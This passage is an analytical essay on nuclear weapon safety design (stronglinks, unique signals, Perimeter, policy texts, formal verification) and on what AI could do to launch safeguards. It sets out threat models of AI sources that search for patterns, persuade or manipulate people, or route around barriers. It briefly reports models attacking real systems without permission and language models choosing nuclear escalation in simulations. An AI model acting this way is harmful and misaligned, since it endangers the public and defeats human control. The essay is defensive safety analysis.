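Letting a machine conclude that someone has decided to use the weapon would be much more dangerous. Sandia has long experience with a simpler version of this, the trajectory signal. In early weapons with the Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety design, this signal came entirely from equipment that sensed the flight. Cooper writes that a signal generated this way, without human input, is difficult to distinguish from an accident.

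Designers tried to improve the signal by sensing more things, such as a wing opening or a motor firing. But these tend to happen in a fixed order, so several together may be little better evidence than one. In one design Cooper describes, 16 checks had to supply the information for 24 events. The program derived each check's contribution from the one before, and two of the checks had nothing to do with flight.

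In the late 1970s, Sandia began mixing a human signal into the flight-generated one. This put a person back into the second subsystem, but it also made both stronglinks depend partly on the same human entry. The one-in-a-million calculation is valid only if the stronglinks are independent. Cooper calls the mixed-signal arrangement an interim solution.

By the early 1980s, the goal was *double intent*, meaning two independent signals from people, with unrelated patterns. The Pershing II missile was the first weapon with a form of it. Sandia prepared two later warheads for double intent, but neither entered service. For one of them, the Air Force had agreed to provide two signals that would have been separate but not independent.

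An AI system that read intelligence reports, messages and sensor data could have far more evidence than a flight sensor. It might conclude that the president's order had failed to get through, or that the president would have given one if still alive. Its evidence would have the same weakness as the evidence from the wing and the motor, because many of the inputs would come from the same events, through the same networks, to the same model.

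The risk of a false inference also depends on how often the system reassesses its evidence. If it did so once a second and wrongly inferred an order once in a million readings, it would make a false inference about every 12 days. Keeping the chance of one below one in a million over a year would require an error rate of about 3 in 100 trillion per reading. This calculation overstates the number of separate chances for error, because readings a second apart resemble one another, but no test could confirm a rate anywhere near that low.

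A machine that acted on its inference would also need the pattern, so it would have to store a copy. If it supplied both signals, one mistake would open both stronglinks.

An AI component may also misjudge what counts as an order, because its task can bias how it reads the evidence. One of Anthropic's models, for example, took a shared company name as permission to attack a real firm. A sensor can mistake a fall for flight, but it has no task to bias its reading.

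### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, came close to inferring an order. Soviet leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond, so they built Perimeter to get a launch order to the surviving missiles even if that happened.

David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the system in detail, drawing on the Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich. The leadership would first switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communications with the leadership had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders as they flew across the country.

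The main dispute is whether a human crew made the last decision to launch. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, leaving that decision to people, but his account rests largely on the recollections of a few participants. Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a machine that would launch by itself. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check how the present version works or how much of it is automatic.

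If Hoffman is right, Perimeter required two human acts, one by the leaders who switched it on and one by the crew. The sensors only determined whether the crew had the authority to act. This design is fairly close to Sandia's preference for human signals over sensed ones. A fully automatic version would have relied on dependent conditions, since one catastrophe could both shake the ground and cut the telephone lines.

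The more a country fears losing its leaders, the more attractive such a system becomes. According to the summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, but Russia does.

### A false warning and a correct signal

An AI system outside the path can still cause a launch. If it convinces the president that an attack is under way, the president may give a genuine order, which would produce a correct signal. The false alarm of 1979 posed the same danger. Neither incompatibility nor the three channel rules protect against this.

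The two-person rule also becomes weaker. Suppose two officers would each spot a false warning nine times out of ten. Both would miss it once in 100 times if they checked independently, but if they rely on the same misleading summary, both could miss it as often as one in ten times, the same rate as either officer alone.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that keeping a human in control is not enough. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning. It is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or needed AI to keep pace with events it had sped up.

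Some of these systems are designed to predict launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes US work on "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. It relies on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, and much of it concerns what may happen soon. But it identifies a difference between a warning and a prediction. In 1979, NORAD's officers could check the satellites and radars directly and see that no missiles were coming. Officers can't check an AI's prediction of a launch tomorrow in this way, because radar will show no missile today whether the prediction is right or wrong.

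Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* offers some evidence of how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. It covers a King's College study of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The article's opening says the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios, but its details show that this figure counts nuclear "signalling". Claude started tactical nuclear strikes in 86 percent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 percent. GPT-5.2 went as far as all-out nuclear war in 14 percent. No model ever chose to accommodate an opponent or de-escalate.

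These percentages are consistent with 14 games per model, which would make the 14 percent two games. The models were also playing leaders in a simulation, not advising real ones, and newer models may behave differently. The effect of deadlines is probably the most relevant finding, because a president warned of a real attack would have limited time to decide. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had to act by a set time.

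### The case for using AI anyway

Advocates of AI components start with the shortage of time. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders would have to detect it, discuss it and decide on a response within that time. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, that faster and stealthier weapons would leave too little time for a human decision. They proposed an AI-based system with responses that leaders would choose in advance.

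Few people in the debate go that far. Agahi argues more modestly that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In the false alarm of 1979, a program that compared each reported attack with a library of past exercises could perhaps have recognized the test data within seconds, without access to codes, patterns or weapons. AI could also find a failing component before it garbled a message, or detect an intruder on a command network. Detecting intruders is close to the cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention.

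The human record also supports the advocates of using AI. People loaded the test data, worked around missile safeguards and compressed the unique signal onto keyboards, so it would be unreasonable to compare AI only with a crew that never makes mistakes.

Whether an AI filter reduces the number of false alarms that officers accept depends on how carefully they judge the ones it lets through. Suppose that officers without AI accept one false alarm in 100, and that an AI filter removes nine out of ten false alarms before anyone sees them. If the officers stay as careful as before, they will accept only one in 1,000 of all false alarms. But if they come to trust the filter and accept one in five of those that get past it, they will accept one in 50 overall, twice as many as without the filter.

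The argument from speed has a similar weakness. AI can give leaders more time to think by analyzing a warning faster, but if both sides use it to act faster instead, each has less time than before. Vaddi and McGuire discuss on ChinaTalk whether better data and decision support reduce nuclear risk or just make escalation faster and more opaque.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for independent "fail-safe reviews" in every nuclear-armed state rather than a ban. These reviews would periodically search for ways that a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The organization also warns that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central, and that tests can adequately validate a technology.

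The advocates' best examples are all tools that raise doubts or find faults, none of which needs to hold the pattern or produce a signal. But the argument for speed soon leads to having a machine infer intent, which Sandia spent years trying to move away from.

### What governments have promised

Most public commitments say that humans must keep control, but they differ in what the control applies to.

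| Text | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Components before or after the decision | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, actions critical to informing and executing it | Policy of the Biden administration |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | Political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 | Yes, in how it is executed | Yes, weapon functions and the validation of orders | Policy statement in a statute |
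| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not named separately | Yes, command, control and communications systems | Nonbinding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Only as part of military decisions in general | No | US officials' account of a meeting |
| Nuclear ban treaty conference, December 2026 | Not named separately | Yes, including early warning | Appeal to states that stayed away |

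The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Defense Department statement of nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise therefore covers actions both before and after the decision. People could disagree, however, about which actions are critical. Someone who has not read Sandia's rules might consider a program that repairs messages on the channel a minor technical convenience.

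The Biden–Xi statement is much narrower. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the two presidents affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could keep this promise while an AI wrote the president's briefing, relayed the order and supplied the pattern for the enabling signal. The statement was still the first agreement between the two countries on AI and nuclear arms together.

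Section 1638 of the FY 2025 NDAA comes closest to addressing the enabling-signal path. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central sentence, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through how weapons function, how communications from command authorities are validated, or a weaker requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. A component that stored a unique signal, or sent one based on its own inference, would be hard to reconcile with this provision.

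But the section contains no test that an engineer could apply. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogs AI laws, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress", a type of provision that usually expresses a view without creating duties. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, is interpreting what the text leaves open, since the central sentence does not mention early warning.

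The UN resolution has the broadest wording of the texts that governments have voted on. Its first paragraph demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

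The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from countries with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The demand is addressed to the nuclear weapon states, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every one of them either opposed the resolution or abstained.

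The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider objection to "a global governance regime" for AI. The US delegation had opposed a companion resolution because it saw that resolution as a step toward such a regime. So the vote need not mean that the United States wants less human control over its weapons than section 1638 describes.

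In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account of the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. The agreement Bessent described covers more kinds of weapon than the 2024 statement, but it still concerns decisions and actions and leaves out the equipment that carries them out. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

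On December 4, at a U.N. conference, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control and named early-warning systems among their concerns. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The rule "Send each event separately," which is more specific than anything in the six texts, is such a safeguard because an inspector can check whether a design complies.

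CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. One government could use such a channel to tell the other that an alarming move was a software failure, but this would help only if the other government believed it.

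## Which protections hold against a source with a goal

Every protection on the enabling-signal path depends on certain conditions, and a source with a goal may be able to remove them. Four kinds of source test different conditions:

- A *biased* source has no goal, like a wire that is stuck or swings between two contacts.
- A *searching* source wants the signal accepted but lacks the pattern. It can look for a copy, try sequences and learn from the results.
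- An *informed* source, as used here, wants the signal accepted and already holds the pattern.
- A *persuader* can get an authorized person to act, through argument, deception, bribery or threats.

One agent can take on several of these roles. An AI system might start by searching, find the pattern in a manual, and then look for someone who could enter it.

### Protections built on the pattern

The public pattern protects a weapon only from sources whose output is unrelated to the pattern. These include a biased source, and a searching source until it finds a copy, which may not take long because the pattern is usually unclassified. An informed source can send the pattern, and a persuader doesn't need to know it because the authorized person being persuaded already does.

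Lock-up limits a source to one try. This works only if the first wrong event reaches the stronglink, so a device that filters out wrong sequences on the way would defeat it. Lock-up helps against a searching source but not against an informed source or a persuader, because neither has to send a wrong event.

Lock-up also limits only the tries at each lock, and many locks may share a pattern. Suppose a factory makes many copies of the ten-step lock with the same pattern, and a thief can see the step at which each one jams. The thief learns one correct step from each jammed lock and uses it on the next. On average the thief ruins five locks and opens the sixth, so lock-up gives no more protection than a single lock that reveals errors and allows retries. The factory can prevent this by giving each lock its own pattern.

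A saboteur who wants to disable the weapon could use lock-up, since one wrong event jams the switch. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the same danger in devices that destroy their own secrets when they detect tampering. An intruder who tampers with such a device can't use it but can still disable it.

Keeping the pattern on a separate item works only if no other copy is within reach. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) states this rule more broadly, saying that a system should never store in advance any information that ought to come only from intended human actions or from the physical conditions of normal use. If an aircraft follows this rule, a source that searches its computers finds no pattern to copy. But separation doesn't protect against a source that already has a copy, and a source that can persuade people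 can ask a crew member to insert the item. Keeping the pattern secret as well would give more protection.

A second stronglink adds less than the accident calculation suggests. Brewer defines two events as independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the likelihood of the other. If each of two locks independently opens for one accidental signal in 1,000, both open for one in a million. But if one signal in 1,000 comes from someone who holds both patterns, both locks open for about one signal in 1,000. Once the first lock has opened, the chance that the second will open too is then about one half rather than one in 1,000, because about half the signals that open the first lock come from someone who knows both patterns.

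### Secret keys and a second person

A secret key can stop a source that knows the pattern, but only if the key is random, the source does not have it, and the lock limits the number of guesses. Without a secret key, a forger has nothing to guess, so Simmons's bound puts the best forger's chance of success at one. A crash may damage the device that checks the key, which makes a key less dependable than the pattern in a crash, so it cannot replace the pattern.

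A persuader who can talk the keyholder into using the key doesn't have to steal it. Coded locks on weapons reduce this danger by keeping the code from the crew, so the persuader has to convince the higher authority that releases it. A believable false warning could still do that.

Two people protect a weapon if they judge separately and from separate information. But a persuader can look for pairs in which both people are easy to convince. If it has a one in 100 chance of convincing any one person, independently of the others, its chance of convincing both members of a given pair is one in 10,000. If it can approach 100 pairs, its chance of convincing at least one pair rises to about 1 percent.

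This assumes that nobody reports the failed approaches. If every failure has an even chance of leading to a report that ends the campaign, the persuader approaches only about two pairs on average, and its overall chance of success falls to about two in 10,000. Reporting therefore limits repeated attempts on people roughly as lock-up limits them on a switch. It works only if people recognize an attempt to manipulate them and the persuader cannot start again under another name.

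Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They conclude that it is risky to give any small group the power to cause a catastrophe, because that makes the group a target for manipulation. They don't want AI to have this power either, so they propose hardware that enforces fixed rules.

### Barriers and missing parts

Isolation of energy depends on the barrier having no openings except the ones its designers know about. It is particularly useful against software that can only send messages, because such a source cannot push energy through the barrier, however much it knows. Its knowledge helps only at the stronglink, the one opening where a correct pattern lets energy through.

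A source that searches may find a path that nobody listed, as the evolved circuits did when they picked up a radio signal. It can do this only if it can vary the equipment around the barrier and observe the results. A source that can persuade people can ask someone to open the barrier or to connect two systems that engineers had kept apart.

A weaklink makes the weapon inoperable only if the danger comes with enough heat or other damage to destroy the weaklink, as it does in a fire. Someone who wants the weapon to work will keep it away from fires, so the weaklink stays intact and gives no protection.

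The physical law behind the weaklink still applies to any source, and a given material melts at the same temperature however intelligent the source is. But an agent with a goal can often choose conditions in which the law does not prevent it from reaching that goal. *Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles*, a 1998 Sandia paper, reports a search for further principles based on physical laws, which found none beyond isolation, inoperability and incompatibility.

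A weapon can also be inoperable because a necessary part is somewhere else. Early US weapons could not produce a nuclear explosion until a crew inserted a capsule of nuclear material, no matter what signal arrived or who sent it. Brewer's design rules still allow for reversible inoperability of this general kind. An AI system that knew every pattern and code would still need a machine or a person to bring the part. The drawback is that bringing the part delays use of the weapon, as inserting the capsule did.

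| Protection | What it needs | Biased source | Searching source | Informed source | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pattern | Output unrelated to the pattern | Holds | Fails once it finds a copy | Fails | Fails |
| Lock-up after one error | Wrong events that reach the switch | Holds | Holds at a single lock | No effect | No effect |
| Pattern on a separate item | No other copy within reach | Holds | Holds if it finds no copy | Fails | Fails if the person has the item |
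| Secret key | Secrecy, randomness and few tries | Holds if the checking device survives | Holds if it cannot find the key | Holds if it knows only the pattern | Fails if the person has the key |
| Isolation of energy | No unknown path | Holds up to the design limits | Doubtful if it can alter nearby equipment | Holds except at the stronglink | Fails if the person can open the barrier |
| Weaklink | Damage that destroys the weaklink first | Holds | No effect if it avoids damage | No effect if it avoids damage | No effect if it avoids damage |
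| Necessary part kept elsewhere | Control over the part | Holds | Holds unless it can move the part | Holds unless it can move the part | Fails if the person can bring the part |
| Two independent people | Separate judgment and information | Catches mistakes, not wiring faults | Holds if both must act | Holds if both must act | Holds unless it convinces both |

Only the accident column has a number, Walske's limit of one in a million. The other columns list conditions, and analysts disagree about whether those columns could have a comparable number.

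### Putting a probability on an attack

Walske's limit could be extended to attacks by multiplying the probability that someone attacks by the probability that the attack succeeds. If a public pattern is the only protection, the second probability is close to one for an informed source. The product is then roughly the probability that such a person decides to attack, so the estimate depends on a guess about human intentions.

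This dispute is about 50 years old. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT established the modern method of calculating accident risks at nuclear reactors, and a proposal known as ERDA-7 soon extended it to theft and sabotage. Durán, Wyss and colleagues (2013) report in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* that Rasmussen rejected the extension because estimates of attack probability could not meet the method's statistical requirements.

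Richardson (1982), at Sandia, examined the ERDA-7 formula in *Comprehensive Safeguards Evaluation Methods and Societal Risk Analysis*. The formula multiplies the frequency of attempts by their chance of success and the harm they would do. He objected that each of these depends on the others. Attackers try more often where they expect to succeed, and they work harder when they have more to gain.

Richardson also gave a numerical example in which a security upgrade cuts an attacker's chance of success from 80 to 30 percent. With plausible errors in the estimates, the formula ranked the upgraded system as riskier 24 percent of the time. That figure overstates the problem because he estimated the frequency and harm of attacks separately for the two versions. If both versions face the same attackers, those errors cancel, and the ranking is wrong only about 5 percent of the time. Uncertainty about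 how often people will attack therefore makes it harder to estimate either design's absolute risk than to compare the two, though his objection that attackers respond to the design still stands.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilistic methods to assess terrorism risk in the journal *Risk Analysis*, while acknowledging the methods' limitations. They regarded expected harm as a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that an attack is not fundamentally different in this respect from an earthquake or an equipment failure. They would replace "one in a million" with expert estimates of how likely an attack is, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do, and these estimates would change as new intelligence arrived.

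Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can read a risk assessment and use it to choose what to do. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking and expects the top two to be well defended and the bottom two to be too difficult will choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

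Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do research of their own. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can strike target A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or target B, with a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. The table gives the expected deaths for each defense, depending on what the attacker can find out first. (If the attacker learns that both attacks would work, the attacker chooses A.)

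| Defense | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy at A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A standard analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends a heavy defense there. That is the best choice if the attacker learns nothing more, but it is worse than a light defense of both targets in the other two cases. Brown and Cox would list the probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know, then choose the defense with the lowest worst-case loss, which here is the light defense of both targets.

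Past records can also mislead a defender about which type of attack is more dangerous. In a hypothetical history from Brown and Cox, 46 percent of type A attacks succeeded and only 11 percent of type B attacks did. But elite attackers succeeded in 50 percent of their type A attacks and 91 percent of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5 percent and 10 percent. Type B was easier for both groups and looked harder only because the elite attackers had mostly chosen type A. If stronger defenses against type A pushed attackers toward type B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

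Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have. Their examples prove that attack probabilities can lead to bad decisions, but not that they always do. In one version of their two-target example, the attacker's research changes the odds only a little, and the standard analysis gives the right answer.

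The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) largely agreed with critics of probabilistic risk assessment. It advised against using the method to design security for sites that hold US nuclear weapons and materials, because there was no comprehensive basis for listing an adversary's strategies or estimating their chances of success. It still recommended some of the method's techniques, along with more imaginative attack scenarios and regular checks on what information an adversary could obtain. For a unique signal, such a check would mean finding out who now has the pattern, which is unnecessary in an accident analysis.

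Brown and Cox's other recommendation, resilience, is of limited use for the weapon itself, because a nuclear detonation can't be reversed the way a power grid can be restored after an attack. A robust choice between defenses is more useful. For example, a designer could reject any arrangement that becomes worthless if one secret leaks.

### Ranking attacks by difficulty

A group at Sandia proposed measuring how hard an attack would be instead of how likely it is. In *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*, Wyss, Clem and colleagues (2010) based their measure on the difficulty of the attack most advantageous to the adversary. Durán and colleagues describe each attack by its scenario, difficulty and consequences. Accident analysts use the same description, with probability in place of difficulty.

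The difficulty of an attack depends on what it requires, such as the number of people, their training, rare tools, help from insiders and secrecy. Analysts look for the lowest capability at which an adversary would still be likely to succeed, then try to raise it. If three routes to the same harm have difficulties of 2, 6 and 9, raising the 6 to 10 achieves little because the attacker can still take the first. Similarly, stronger encryption on the channel adds little if the easiest route is to persuade the person who holds the card with the pattern.

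An engineer would state what the easiest unauthorized use would require, such as two corrupt insiders from separate organizations and a current code, instead of giving a probability like "one in a million". This requirement is not an estimate of whether anyone will try, and it doesn't change overnight when a hostile group forms or changes its plans, though an attack probability might.

In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, Wyss (2022) objects to using attack probabilities for decisions that must last for years. Over that time the uncertainty becomes so large that it can hide an otherwise clear choice between two protections. He accepts that analysts can always express their beliefs as numbers, and that intelligence about a particular threat can justify guarding a particular target this week.

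Wyss also argues that difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than likelihood. That assumption looks weaker for attacks that AI can carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every run. A difficulty rating that assumed the attack required scarce human expertise would have been out of date once that model was released.

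AI also makes it harder to rank all attacks on a single scale of difficulty. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is hard to compare across very different adversaries. An AI agent may easily find a flaw in a large program that a crew member would struggle to find, but it can't turn a key without help, which a crew member can do easily. A designer would probably need to rank attacks separately for each kind of source and make the easiest attack in each ranking harder.

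### Treating accidents and attacks as one problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from the system to be protected rather than the adversary. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), she argues that safety and security are both different from reliability, and that security should cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. She recommends analyzing safety and security with methods based on systems theory, which studies how the parts of a system control one another.

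In this approach, analysts first list unacceptable losses, then the limits on behavior that would prevent them. They then check whether each control action would cause harm if given, withheld, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too early or too late. Intent hardly matters at this stage. For a nuclear weapon, one limit might be that no correct pattern may reach the stronglink without an authorized order. A short circuit, a bored crew member, a well-meaning keyboard designer and an AI assistant could all break that limit.

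A protection that works regardless of intent is useful when intent is unclear or hard to classify. The Department of Energy treats a technician's deliberate shortcut as an accident if there is no malice, even though the technician has a goal. Anthropic changed its explanation of why its models attacked real systems, but physically disconnecting the models from the internet would have prevented the incidents under either explanation. An engineer can require that disconnection without deciding what an agent believes or wants.

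An engineer choosing how to enforce a limit still has to consider whether the source has a goal. An ordinary checksum, for example, works well for rejecting messages altered by noise but gives no protection against a forger. Systems analysts who extend the method to security therefore include deliberate acts among the ways each limit could fail. If they miss a cause, an undirected source is unlikely to trigger it, but a source with a goal may search for it. The method also replaces a requirement such as "one in a million" with a set of limits and an argument that the system enforces them, so it gives no figure for how strong a control has to be.

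### What a proof can guarantee

Tegmark and Omohundro want a guarantee that holds for any agent, however capable. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They would let AI write programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs meet safety rules set by people. Such a proof is easy to check even though it may be very hard to find, and they cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. Secure hardware would block any program or action that lacks a valid proof.

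A three-step lock with the pattern A B B shows what such a proof can achieve. The lock starts with a count of zero, adds one after each correct step, opens at three and jams permanently after a wrong step. At the start, the count equals the number of correct steps so far, and each further step either keeps the two equal or jams the lock. The lock can therefore open only if its first three inputs were A B B, regardless of the sender.

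The proof doesn't exclude a thief who knows that the pattern is A B B. To exclude the thief, the designer would have to define "authorized" in terms the lock can check. The one-time tag from authentication theory does this with a secret key, and its proof holds against a forger with unlimited computing power. That proof assumes that the forger has no information about the key beyond what the tagged message reveals, but mathematics can't establish whether somebody has photographed the key.

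For nuclear launch, Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that permits each action only under precisely specified conditions. If one condition is a person's approval, a persuader can still try to obtain it. If the hardware relies on sensors instead, it has to infer that a launch is justified, and someone may deceive the sensors, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the problems that researchers have yet to solve. (Their example of lax nuclear security, a launch code of eight zeros, is a story the Air Force denies.)

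"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI," by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that proof is the only way to be safe. It cites Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of assumptions can be proved from them. Since computers have finitely many states, the paper reasons, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This argument is sound if the machine's description is complete, but in practice the description may omit something. Engineers who forget to include the locked door around a computer may be unable to prove it safe even though nobody can reach it. They may also prove a computer safe when it isn't, because they forgot a radio path.

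*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is mainly about that gap between the description and the device. Its example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs. They proved nothing about the descent itself or the effects of a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

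*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He suggested that a proof that relies on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revised their theories. This seems a remote worry for a steel switch. A proof about the switch is far more likely to omit something ordinary, such as a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

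A commenter on Dickson's essay accepted some of his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro but said he had attacked a stronger claim than other researchers had made. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. The commenter pointed out that the actual proposals include narrower guarantees, such as that a synthesizer cannot make certain known pathogens or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

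Other defenders of the approach concede that engineers rarely use formal proofs today, which is some evidence of serious obstacles. They expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and so far they have been right. But making proofs easier to produce does not by itself make the description of the physical world more accurate, so Dickson's main objection remains.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favors formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. This seems fair for a stronglink, whose logic is simple enough to prove correct. Spray and Cooper's design also reduces the number of components whose behavior in a crash engineers have to predict. Engineers still have to test the hardware, and a proof that the logic is correct doesn't establish who sent the signal.

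In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. A quantitative bound does not require a complete proof, but it raises the dispute between Ezell and his critics again. If the bound covers what people or AI systems will choose to do, someone has to estimate those choices, and the people or systems may respond to the estimate.
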